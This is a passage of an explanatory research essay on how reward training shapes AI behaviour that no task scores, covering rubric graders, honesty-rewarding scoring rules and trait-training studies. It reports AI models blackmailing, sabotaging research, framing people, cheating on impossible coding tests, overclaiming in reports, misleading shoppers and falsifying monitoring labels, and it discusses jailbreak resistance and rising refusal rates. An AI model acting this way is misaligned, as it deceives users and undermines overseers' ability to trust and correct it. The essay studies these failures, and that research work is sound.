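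These faults have partial remedies. A stronger grader helped in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, and a developer can require the grader to quote the text that justifies each credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model gains less by exploiting any one weakness. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best, and the method raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3 percent on one outside test and 7 percent on the other. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests concentrating such work on the best answers, arguing that the grader's accuracy there is what matters for training and that a good average over ordinary answers can be misleading.

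### What the rubric's author did not foresee

Even a perfect grader would apply only the criteria it was given. Mahmoud and colleagues used strong judges to compare the original model with one trained using the stronger grader. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who assessed the answers as a whole without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded mentioning things, so a false statement that no criterion covered could leave a long answer's score unchanged.

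Rubrics can include "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all of these criteria from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 percent. They suggest that good pitfall criteria are hard to write because the rubric's author has to anticipate how the model will fail.

Another option is to add criteria after failures appear. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model and used the differences to write new criteria during training. This improved results by up to 8 percent over fixed rubrics. It's a good answer to the objection that nobody can foresee every failure, as long as the failure shows up in the training answers. If an agent never encounters another firm's server in training, there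 are no answers involving one to compare.

### Making it worthwhile to admit ignorance

Part of the problem with honesty is that the usual scoring discourages it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, including SWE-bench, score answers this way.

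Their repair is to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. One that is 70 percent sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should say that it doesn't know. Setting t to 0 brings back ordinary marking.

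Because the instructions state the confidence target, a developer can ask the same questions at several targets and check whether the model answers more selectively as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring. They argue that a separate honesty test would do less, since developers would still benefit when their models guess on the main benchmarks.

The score rewards honesty without access to the model's beliefs. A lucky guess still earns a point, but over many questions a model that guesses when its confidence is below the target loses more than it gains. The method needs an answer key, though, and nobody has one for the shop owner's question about her March sales. Kalai and colleagues also accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and the cautious answer to the shop owner fits none of them neatly.

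### Training a model to state its confidence

The confidence target is a proposal for tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a related idea into training. Their model gives an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established measure of forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. If the model claims to be certain, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, and no other stated probability earns more. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when stating the true probability earns the best expected score.

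A model might try to cheat by giving a deliberately wrong answer and accurately reporting zero confidence in it. That scores 0, while an honest answer with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.36 on average. In general, an honest answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some proper rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would average about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberate mistake would score higher.

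Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that came with paragraphs of evidence. They had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question. Like the shop owner's assistant, the model often had incomplete evidence, while the grader knew the answer. The gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and 3 points with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 percent with the ordinary reward and 62.1 percent with the new one.

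Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Some of the improvement carried over to six other question sets, where the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for ordinary training and 40 for the untrained model. But 21 points is still a large error, and Damani and colleagues note that their model can assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

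### Judging advice with simulated hindsight

A developer who can't wait for the student's June exam could simulate what happens by then. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on shopping advice in *RLHS*. A language model plays a customer, who might want a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. The customer judges which of two conversations was more helpful, either straight afterwards (ordinary feedback) or after learning from a simulation how the purchase turned out (hindsight feedback).

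Under ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real benefit fell. In one example, the assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none of the products had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, satisfaction was about equal, at 3.74 out of 5 with ordinary training and 3.69 with hindsight training. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, satisfaction was 2.65 with ordinary training and 3.71 with hindsight training. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 percent with ordinary training and 23 percent with hindsight training. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers assigned the requirements, but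 it found a large difference among real people.

The simulator can be wrong. Liang and colleagues reply that its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant has nothing to gain by creating false hopes. This removes a reason to mislead, but the errors remain. If a simulator wrongly predicted that students learn as much from copied solutions as from hints, training on it could favour copied solutions. The shop simulator only had to establish whether a product met a requirement, whereas one for the algebra student would have to forecast several months of learning. A developer could check such a forecast against the randomised trial of hints and solutions, but would have to repeat the check as students and courses changed.

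### Testing whether a model has the right reasons

Rubrics can also cover conduct, and OpenAI has used them to train beneficial traits. But a model can give the right moral answer for a bad reason, or because it has seen the same dilemma before. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mainly check whether a model's judgments match people's. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities have called in *Nature* for more demanding tests. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a news report, describes their distinction between moral performance, giving answers that appear ethical, and moral competence, giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations.

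The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the *Nature* paper's co-authors works, gives the example of deciding who receives an organ transplant. No test can include every patient a model might have to assess, so the co-authors think proof of competence would be the best evidence that the model will behave well at scale.

The score should therefore measure whether the model's answer depends on the right facts, which a developer could test with pairs of cases. The note about Anna and Ben should change when its purpose changes from a promotion to a party, but stay the same when the two employees swap names. The same method could test restraint. The faulty server in the nightly-upload task would belong to the customer in one version and to a different firm in the other. An agent that changes the settings in both versions hasn't taken into account who owns the server.

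Scoring pairs like these requires agreement on which facts are relevant, and people disagree about that in ethics at least as much as physicians do about medical answers. Everyone may accept that swapping names shouldn't matter, but fewer would agree on whether a transplant patient's age should. The developer could score only the uncontroversial pairs, which would leave the hardest judgments unscored.

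Rewarding success on the pairs would also make them weaker evidence. A model trained on them might learn to react to the facts that testers like to vary, such as the owner of a server, without becoming sensitive to others. The developer would need to keep some considerations out of training and test the model on those.

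## Two small models of how scored training changes unscored behaviour

Two models small enough to work through by hand show how neighbouring scored tasks, pretraining, chance and side effects can shape unscored behaviour. In these models, the four are parts of the same equations, not competing theories, and more than one can act on the same behaviour. A linear predictor shows what can happen in unscored situations, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows what can happen to unscored aspects of behaviour.

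### A linear predictor with one scored task

Suppose one number describes how readily the coding agent asks before it acts. At 0 it goes ahead, and at 1 it asks. The agent computes this number as a weighted sum of three features of a request. The first is how much vaguer the request is than an ordinary one, so it is negative for an unusually clear request. The second is how far the work involves another firm's property. The third is whether the file format is unfamiliar.

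Before scored training, the weights are (0.2, 0.5, s). Pretraining has given the agent a slight tendency to ask about vague requests and a stronger one to ask about other people's property. Pretraining contained nothing about the file format, so the random seed determines s. The suite contains one scored task, a vague request with features (1, 0, 0). Asking is the right response, so the target is 1, and the agent starts at 0.2.

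One target can't determine three weights, because any weights whose first entry is 1 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches one of these solutions by repeatedly changing the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With squared error, each step adds a small multiple of (y − f(x))x to the weights, where x is the scored input, y is its target and f(x) is the agent's current output. The second and third features are 0 in the scored task, so their weights never change, and training ends with the weights (1, 0.5, s).

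The same reasoning works for any number of scored tasks. Every step adds multiples of scored inputs, so the trained output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ).

Here f₀(x) is the output before training, and k(x, xᵢ) multiplies the matching features of x and xᵢ and adds up the results. The coefficients aᵢ must make the output equal the target on every scored task. If K is the table of k values between all pairs of scored tasks, this condition is Ka = y − f₀(X), where X stands for all the scored inputs. Solving it for a gives

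f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The first term is what the agent would have done anyway. In the second term, y − f₀(X) is how wrong the agent was on the scored tasks, and k(x, X) measures how similar the new input is to each of them. K⁻¹ allows for overlap between scored tasks, so that two similar ones don't count twice. (It exists as long as no scored input is a weighted sum of the others.)

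In the example, K is 1 and the initial error is 0.8, so training changes the output for any request by 0.8 times its first feature.

| Request | Features | Before | After | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, slightly involving another firm's property | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.23 | 0.95 | Interpolation |
| Ordinary, on another firm's server | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pretraining |
| Ordinary, in an unfamiliar file format | (0, 0, 1) | s | s | Chance |
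| Unusually clear, on another firm's server | (−0.5, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | Side effect |

The side effect arises because vagueness and clarity share a weight. When the agent learned to ask about vague requests, it also learned not to ask about clear ones, even when they involve someone else's server. The second term of the formula produces both interpolation, where the similarity is 0.9, and the side effect, where it is −0.5. The effects of pretraining and chance are in f₀.

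Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove that gradient descent in this linear setting ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights. They also split the result into what training from zero would have produced and what remains of the starting function. In the example, these are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, s). Zhang and colleagues study random starts, where the remainder is pure error, and they propose a way to cancel it. In a pretrained agent, the remainder also includes the 0.5 that makes the agent ask about other people's property, and the developer would want to keep that.

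Training that stops early makes only part of each change. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the output at every moment of training. When training has removed half the error on the scored task, the output for the nearby vague request has reached 0.59, and the output for the clear request on another firm's server has fallen to 0.2.

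### How far the linear model applies

A linear approximation can describe small changes to a real network around its starting point, even though the network isn't linear in its weights. In this approximation, an input's features are how sensitive the output is to each weight, and two inputs are similar if the same changes to the weights would affect both. Two requests could look alike to a person but have little similarity in this sense, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues show that the approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but they found that it closely matched several networks of practical size.

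Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested pretrained language models on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They found that further training often followed the linear account when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) used a related first-order account to predict how fine-tuning changes a model's alignment.

The nearest-fit result of Zhang and colleagues doesn't extend to cross-entropy, the usual error measure for predicting words, because cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) shows that the linear theory predicts very slow learning from a random start. With n examples and d input dimensions, the error shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)). At 100 dimensions, halving that bound would take about 20 billion times as much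 data, so the theory may not fully explain why real networks do well. This objection matters less for a pretrained model, whose starting function is far from random. Further training can also change the features. If the agent comes to represent ownership differently, similarities measured before training will no longer predict its behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

For unscored aspects, the question is how training divides probability among different answers to the same input. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

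Σ p(y)r(y) − τ Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − τ log(p(y)/p₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

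p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief on evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, and the reward acts as the evidence.

Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so training preserves the ratio between their probabilities in the reference model. Suppose a correct repair earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and τ is 0.5. Training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, before rescaling. The agent's closing message may be candid about its remaining doubts or overclaim, but this does not affect the reward. The table gives two possible reference models and the result of training each, in rounded percentages.

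| | Correct, candid | Correct, overclaiming | Wrong, candid | Wrong, overclaiming | All candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before | 30 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 75 |
| Model A after | 62 | 21 | 13 | 4 | 75 |
| Model B before | 10 | 30 | 45 | 15 | 55 |
| Model B after | 21 | 62 | 13 | 4 | 33 |

Training raises both models from 40 percent correct to 83 percent. Model A is as candid when it is right as when it is wrong, so its overall candour doesn't change. Model B is candid in a quarter of its correct answers and three quarters of its wrong ones, so its overall candour falls as correct answers become more common. It might have learned this difference from text in which people who could fix a bug rarely mentioned doubts and people who couldn't often did.

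Model B's overall candour falls from 55 to 33 percent even though nothing scored it. The drop is a side effect of a pattern in the reference model, so pretraining and pressure on the score together explain it. It looks worse than it is in one respect, because three quarters of the model's wrong answers still include an admission of doubt, and the share of answers that are both wrong and overclaiming falls from 15 to 4 percent. A developer would see this only by measuring candour separately for right and wrong repairs.

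The same preservation applies to how a model reaches an answer. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, 2026) shows that when the reward depends only on the final answer, different chains of reasoning to the same answer keep the relative proportions they had in the reference model. If half of the reference model's correct solutions to a problem rely on a lucky guess, then at the optimum half of the trained model's correct solutions will too.

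The penalty also limits how common a rare behaviour can become. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image models, points out that a reward of 0 or 1 can't make any output more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as before. At τ = 0.5, an answer style that appears once in 10,000 attempts can't become more common than about 7 in 10,000. At τ = 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is too large to have much effect.

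This formula treats each input separately, and developers normally apply both the reward and the penalty only to training inputs. The formula therefore can't predict what the agent will do on another firm's server if no training task involves one. A model needs some link between inputs to predict this, such as the shared weights of the linear predictor.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study such a link in a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. If the training target retains both and the model has already learned the old behaviour correctly, that behaviour shifts only through its overlap with the new one, and the effect shrinks exponentially as the two move apart. If the model only imitates examples of the new behaviour, the old one's share of the mixture falls to zero, however well the model had learned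 it. That would fit the earlier finding by Tu and colleagues that most of the fall in unanswered questions had already happened in a model trained only by imitation, although a two-part mixture is much simpler than a language model.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Many developers leave out the KL penalty when training on checkable tasks. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that without it, a model earns full reward by always being correct, however it divides its probability among correct answers. A model that is always correct and candid scores the same as one that is always correct and overclaims, so the result depends on the starting point, the training algorithm and chance.

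The starting point can still have a strong influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance acts as an implicit KL penalty, but says the exact formula probably doesn't hold in that case.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called ProRL, which keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. This is done because the growing penalty would otherwise eventually stall progress. After each replacement, the reward can multiply the probabilities again. If Model B reached the optimum twice in this way, it would be 97 percent correct and its candour would fall to 26 percent.

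Training usually stops short of the optimum, which makes these changes smaller. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the formula on Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, with two simplified tasks. In one, the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other it chose which of twelve steps to take next in checking a physics solution. They used the formula to predict how eight rounds of training would change the probability of each choice. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics steps.

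To get this agreement, Song and Zhu had to fit the penalty strength to the data. The fitted strength was 3.04 times the nominal value in the safety task and 3.45 times in the physics task. If Model B fell short by a factor of three, its candour would drop only from 55 to 47 percent. The evidence comes from choices among a few fixed options with known rewards, so it is weaker support for applying the formula to free text such as a closing message.

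Training can also miss the optimum by concentrating probability on too few outputs. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols and earns a reward when the first and last match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. Each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the model can't reproduce the ideal distribution exactly. It can repeat one correct sequence more easily than it can produce all nine in proportion. With a weak penalty (τ = 0.1), it put 97 percent of its probability on a single sequence, even though a model of the same kind could come much closer to the ideal.

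Larger models depart from the formula in a related way. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares language models before and after RLVR on problems that the original models could sometimes solve. On 2 to 3 percent of these problems, the trained model never succeeded in the sampled attempts and kept repeating one wrong answer, often the original model's most common one. If the formula had held for those problems, training could only have made correct answers more likely. A similar collapse in the coding agent could leave it with one habitual closing message, and the proportions in its reference model would then be a poor guide to how candid that message is.

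## The view that scored tasks settle behaviour in the gaps between them

In the linear predictor, learning to ask about one vague request also taught the agent to ask about another, because the two shared a feature. If a small set of features governed all of a model's conduct, developers could settle its behaviour in unscored situations by scoring others. On this view, a model rewarded for varied good conduct learns traits such as truthfulness and caution, and applies them in new situations. A suite then only has to sample the possible situations, as a poll samples voters.

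Scoring varied tasks helps because it favours shared traits over local rules. Suppose every situation has one feature for honesty, which is the same in all domains, and one feature for its own domain. If a developer scores honesty only in health, gradient descent divides the change equally between the two weights, and a new domain gets half of it. If the developer scores twelve domains, all twelve change the honesty weight, but each domain weight is changed only by its own domain. The honesty weight then accounts for 12/13 of the change in each scored domain, so an unscored thirteenth domain gets 92 percent of that change. This calculation assumes that the model already represents honesty in health and honesty in law as the same feature.

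### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether traits carry over in this way, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described fifteen traits they wanted in a model, including truthfulness, fairness, corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), planning for what could go wrong, and bounded initiative (taking on an unclear task in steps that people can review and undo). They also described twelve domains, including health, law, engineering, creative writing and games. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that each combined a trait with a domain and came with their own rubric.

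In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on a warehouse's 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. Changing the brightness means updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. The rubric favours the least risky plan that works, such as a workaround that leaves the firmware alone. Any update should cover only a few robots on chargers and include conditions for stopping, and the answer should state the remaining risk. The coding agent would need similar caution with another firm's server.

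Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One, the baseline, was trained only on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning tasks. The other, the trait model, was trained on the same mix with 5 percent replaced by trait conversations. On new trait conversations, the trait model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

They then ran 53 public and internal evaluations built separately from the training data, covering deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring), safety and health. The trait model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. One of the improvements was on an evaluation of deceptive tool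 use, although the trait data had not specifically rewarded good conduct in tool use.

The conversations alone did not produce these gains. A model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten evaluations, while the trait model was significantly better on seven. A suite that samples the right situations can therefore still fail if its graders reward the wrong thing.

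### From health advice to programming

The training data covered twelve domains, so some of the evaluations were bound to cover the same subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained two more models on narrower data. For the first, they removed every health and science conversation from the trait data. This model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some with rubrics written by physicians.

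The researchers trained the other model only on health conversations, then tested it on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. The average improvement was 11.3 points. On programming tasks that test whether a model will cheat when the task is impossible, its score for behaving well rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The researchers got the idea for the experiment from the reverse effect, in which training on narrow misconduct leads to misconduct elsewhere.

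This is good evidence that training can affect behaviour well beyond the subject it scores. It is weaker evidence that training one kind of good conduct produces the others, because the run limited the subject more than the kinds of conduct, and a health conversation can call for truthfulness, caution and respect for a patient's choices.

The training also did not settle how the model behaves. A model that scores 0.400 still cheats a lot. In a related test of whether a monitor can catch misconduct, the twelve-domain model and the baseline misbehaved at almost the same rate on impossible programming tasks, in just under half of cases.

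A trait should also survive attempts to override it. When Jagadeesh and colleagues opened conversations with instructions to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell by 0.251 and the trait model's by 0.119. The trait model also held up better after further training on bad medical advice. But the comparison model in that experiment had not yet been through this reinforcement learning, and a long run on ordinary tasks might have given it the same resistance.

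### Other explanations for the gains

OpenAI wrote the trait data, trained both models and built many of the evaluations. The trait model also did better on evaluations built by outside researchers, such as DeceptionBench and MASK, which test deception and honesty. But the baseline depends on OpenAI's training mix, so the comparison is hard for anyone else to repeat. The error bars measure variation between sampled answers, not between training runs, so training with a different seed might change some of the results.

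The trait model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, which look less like tests. The trait model did better on 14 of these, but the average improvement was only 3.6 points. The improvement seems to hold in ordinary use, although it may be smaller than the headline figure.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait model refused in 23.9 percent of cases on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and in 2.7 percent of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 percent. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases in which neither model refused, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 measure the traits it was trained on, and without those the average is about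 0.06. On two of the evaluations most relevant to honesty, which test for scheming and for deception in a model's reasoning, the difference almost disappears. Refusal can be the right response to some of these prompts, so leaving out refusals may understate the improvement.

The trait model also scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on a test of software engineering and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that good conduct didn't reduce the model's ability. It could also mean that the trait conversations made the model more capable or more careful in general, and that this general improvement produced some of the alignment gains.

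### Training on an actual game

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks much further from everyday conduct. They used the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other sees that choice before deciding. In one version, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. Each player is equally likely to move first or second.

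They used this game to make two agents, each trained on 400 worked examples with different payoffs. The self-interested agent maximises its own expected points. The Kantian agent gives equal weight to its own expected points and to what it would get if the other player used the same strategy.

Suppose a player cooperates when moving first and has to choose a policy for moving second after the other player has cooperated. Under the examples' assumptions about how other people play, betrayal earns 51.2 points on average and cooperation 49.7, so the self-interested agent betrays. Against a player with the same strategy, betrayal averages 62 points and cooperation 81. The Kantian agent's totals are 56.6 for betrayal and 65.3 for cooperation, so it cooperates.

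Chen, Hansen and Lu report in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that Kantian training raised GPT-4o's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 0.22 to 0.84. Accuracy on part of a test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97, while the rate of false factual answers didn't change. In a simulated market, when the instructions stressed long-run profit, unmodified GPT-4o set the highest prices and the Kantian agents set the lowest.

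These effects are surprisingly large for 400 examples of one game, but their cause is unclear. Every example also demonstrated careful step-by-step reasoning. The jailbreak test used only 100 prompts, and Lu and colleagues give scores for a single fine-tuned model. Comparing the two agents on the same safety tests would help identify the cause. If the self-interested agent resisted jailbreaks just as well, the moral content of the training could not explain the improvement.

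The self-interested agent didn't fully learn self-interest, even in games. In a trust game, where it could return part of an investment or keep everything for a higher payoff, it returned money 55 percent of the time. It also cooperated every time it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma. In one case it did so even though, given its stated beliefs about the other player, cooperation was worth 27.5 points and betrayal about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that it learned this habit from training data that included many games where cooperating first was the best choice. The agent seems to have repeated an action that fitted its training examples in games where a self-interested player would have chosen differently.

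### Reasons and examples

If a model can learn the wrong habit from correct examples, explaining the examples might help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional scenarios in which Claude works as an agent with a strong goal and could pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

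They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still declined in every example, but the new answers said more about its ethical reasons. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3 percent. A check with datasets of equal size gave similar results.

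In the most efficient training data, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice, but the assistant itself was never tempted. Three million tokens (words or word fragments) of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Learning to give good advice in conversation therefore improved the model's behaviour when it had to act, as the trait view predicts.

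To prepare the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, close to where it had started. As in OpenAI's experiment with helpfulness rewards, putting the model in relevant situations did little without a good standard for its answers.

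The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. The extra instructions could also have made the answers more cautious, more open or more deferential, and the rewriting step could have changed the advice as well as the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why their methods work. Most of these experiments also trained the model to imitate good answers rather than to earn a score, although the researchers report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

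They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. This supports the idea that a model can learn a general character and act on it in new situations. But nobody scored the documents, so the result doesn't support the further claim that this character has to come from scored tasks.

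Other results from Anthropic count against the trait view. Before this work, the company had trained Claude's good conduct almost entirely in ordinary chat, and that training did not carry over well enough to its work as an agent with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was later trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents four cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI or coached whistleblowers. These cases show that the training leading developers now use doesn't reliably prevent such conduct, though four cases can't show how common it is.

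### One trait or several

If a single trait produced all good conduct, a model that did well on one alignment evaluation would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. They ranked the models on each evaluation and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.107, which is weak but probably not due to chance, because when they shuffled the scores at random, the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95 percent of shuffles.

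If one trait affected every evaluation equally and nothing else linked them, a correlation of 0.107 would mean that the trait explained about 11 percent of the differences between models on each evaluation. Some of that could reflect general ability. After Jagadeesh and colleagues allowed for the models' scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063.

Some pairs of evaluations were more strongly correlated than the average. The score for beneficial traits correlated at 0.84 with DeceptionBench and 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy. But two tests of reward hacking, which should measure much the same thing, were not strongly correlated. One weighted combination of all the evaluations accounted for 28.2 percent of the variation between models, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent in shuffled data. Combinations calculated with one evaluation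 left out predicted how models ranked on that evaluation, with an average correlation of 0.288. These results are more consistent with several groups of related behaviours than with a single trait.

Weak correlations don't rule out broad effects from training. Among the members of a gym, running speed and grip strength may have little to do with each other, yet a varied exercise programme can improve both. Similarly, training on fifteen traits could improve many evaluations by strengthening several separate dispositions. A developer who relied on this would have to make sure that the suite exercised each of them, since a gap in one would not show up in the scores for the others. (How many tasks that would take is a separate problem.)

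### What makes two situations similar

The trait view can explain almost any result after the fact, because an evaluation can be called similar to the training tasks if its scores improve and different if they don't. To make a prediction, researchers have to measure the similarity, as the model represents it, before training.

Kutasov and colleagues found that giving an assistant tools it doesn't need affects how a model treats a harmful request, although a person would consider the request the same. They added descriptions of tools that were never useful to chat-based training tasks and made the background instructions more varied, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. Training on a mix that included these tasks reduced misconduct in the agent scenarios somewhat faster. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to misbehave when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, although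 its choices were otherwise the same.

Wording can matter in games too. Lu and colleagues trained another version of their self-interested agent without the message describing its identity. In the trust game, this version returned money 9 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the original. They consider the effect of these identity messages limited overall, but here the message strongly affected whether self-interest carried over from one game to the next.

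Training on health conversations improved the model's conduct in programming, even though the two look very different to a person. The health conversations could hardly have taught the model that inventing a medical citation and faking a test result are both dishonest, so it must have learned that connection elsewhere, either in the other 95 percent of its tasks or before reinforcement learning began. Pretraining is the more likely source, because it includes a vast amount of text in which people describe both as cheating. If so, scored tasks can strengthen honesty, but where the model applies it depends largely on what it learned from that text.

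## The view that pretraining settles it

If a model associates inventing a citation with faking a test result before it receives any reward, pretraining may also determine how it behaves where no task scores it. Pretraining text depicts people with whole sets of habits and values. A model that learns to imitate one of those people could pick up all of that person's habits and values, including those no developer scored.

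### From many characters to one assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account of AI assistants. Predicting text well requires some grasp of the people in it. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model can't continue the story convincingly without representing that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. The model learns from a vast body of text to simulate real people, fictional characters, and AI systems from films and news reports, all of which Marks and colleagues call personas. Post-training selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant.

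When rewards draw out a persona for the Assistant, the persona's other traits come with it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the same values shape both. A company might reward its coding agent only for passing tests. If those rewards draw out a conscientious programmer, the agent will probably leave another firm's server alone, because conscientious programmers in the pretraining text usually do. If they draw out someone who does whatever gets the job finished, the agent may use the password to get in.

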